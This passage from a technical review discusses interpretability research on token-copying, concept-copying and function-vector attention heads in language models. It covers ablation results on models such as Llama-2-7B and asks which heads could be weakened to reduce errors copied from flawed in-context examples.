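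The sentence-level row, which is closest to the film reviews, is the exception. Accuracy there fell from 39.2% to 9.4%. HAPAX did better on these tasks when the answer was missing from the prompt, which suggests that it avoids repeating labels it has already seen. Six of its ten heads with the strongest induction-like attention made the token they attended to less likely. In ordinary classification the right label nearly always appears in the examples, so a model like this would do badly even when the examples are correct.

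HAPAX also did much worse on ordinary text. After 5,000 steps its validation loss was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the normal model. Much of the gap presumably comes from repeated phrases, which HAPAX was not trained to predict. Şahin and colleagues report similar trends at 2.8 billion parameters, but accuracy is low throughout the table, and larger models may behave differently.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

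HAPAX discourages copying throughout training. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models copy in two ways that rely on different heads. Token-copying heads, known as induction heads, repeat the next token, while concept-copying heads copy a whole word or name.

To tell heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words, the researchers used words that take several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a model may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". When a model is about to repeat the word, a token-copying head makes "w" more likely. A head that also makes the following token, "ax", more likely is probably copying the whole word. They ranked all heads by each kind of copying in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and found little overlap between the two sets of top heads.

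They then removed the top heads of each kind by mean ablation. Each prompt listed ten words, followed by a matching list that the model had to continue. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Without token-copying heads | Without concept-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Repeat English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translate into English | Unaffected | Falls |
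| Give synonyms or antonyms | Unaffected | Falls |

Llama-3 and OLMo-2 behaved similarly, but Pythia's results without token-copying heads were less clear. After the researchers removed 32 token-copying heads, Llama-2 paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat word for word. Llama-3 rewrote a Python loop more compactly.

Concept-copying heads differ from function-vector heads, though their scores are weakly related. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of concept-copying heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one, the model translated a different word but still answered in Chinese. When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model still translated the original word, but into English instead of Russian.

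### Which heads could be weakened

Weakening token-copying heads with low function-vector scores appears to do the least harm. In models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, removing these heads reduced performance only slightly on Yin and Steinhardt's word tasks. Weakening them would mainly impair exact copying of text without much meaning, such as serial numbers, passwords and variable names. A firm that uses codes such as "K4" and "R9" should therefore test the model on them before adopting this intervention.

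Removing those heads may not prevent many errors, however. Models could still copy English words after losing either kind of copying head, so a model could still repeat a wrong "Positive" or a false "Beijing" by copying its meaning. Literal induction heads may also be the wrong target, because Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that match examples of the same class, not repeated text. The heads whose removal least impairs learning from context could also be the ones that contribute least to copied errors.

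Removing the five heads from GPT-J lowered performance by only about 1.3 points after correct demonstrations, but the loss is probably larger on unusual tasks. Most of the 14 test datasets use labels with ordinary meanings, so the model could rely on what it already knew. Nobody seems to have measured how well GPT-J learns arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" without those heads, or how many of the five are function-vector heads, though both would be simple to check. Any search for harmful heads could also use the exclusion rule to spare the 2% of heads that rank highest as function-vector heads, about 20 of 1,024 in Llama-2-7B. Sparing them matters most when the examples are the only source of the answer, as in Jiao and colleagues' puzzles with one corrupted example. A function-vector head might look harmful there just because it responds to what the examples contain.

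Sparing function-vector heads may leave part of the error in place. A consistent swap is itself a task, so these heads may summarise the swapped rule as readily as the normal one. Yin and Steinhardt used only correct examples to measure the effect of removing these heads, so their experiments don't show whether this happens.

These removal and training experiments cover only fairly small models, up to about 8 billion parameters. Function-vector heads mattered more relative to induction heads as models grew, so weakening induction heads might impair learning from examples even less in a much larger model, but that is an extrapolation. Most of the models are base models, although Gao and Gao report that the base model's heads still do the retrieving after instruction tuning.

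The experiments also cover few languages. Feucht and colleagues tested translation with word lists in five languages, using models trained mainly on English text. None of these experiments removed copying heads from a model classifying reviews in a language such as Hindi or Finnish, where words often split into more tokens and the balance between copying tokens and copying meanings could differ. The head-removal tests also scored short answers, usually a single word or its first token, so they give little evidence of how weakening these heads would affect a long reply that has to quote a contract accurately.
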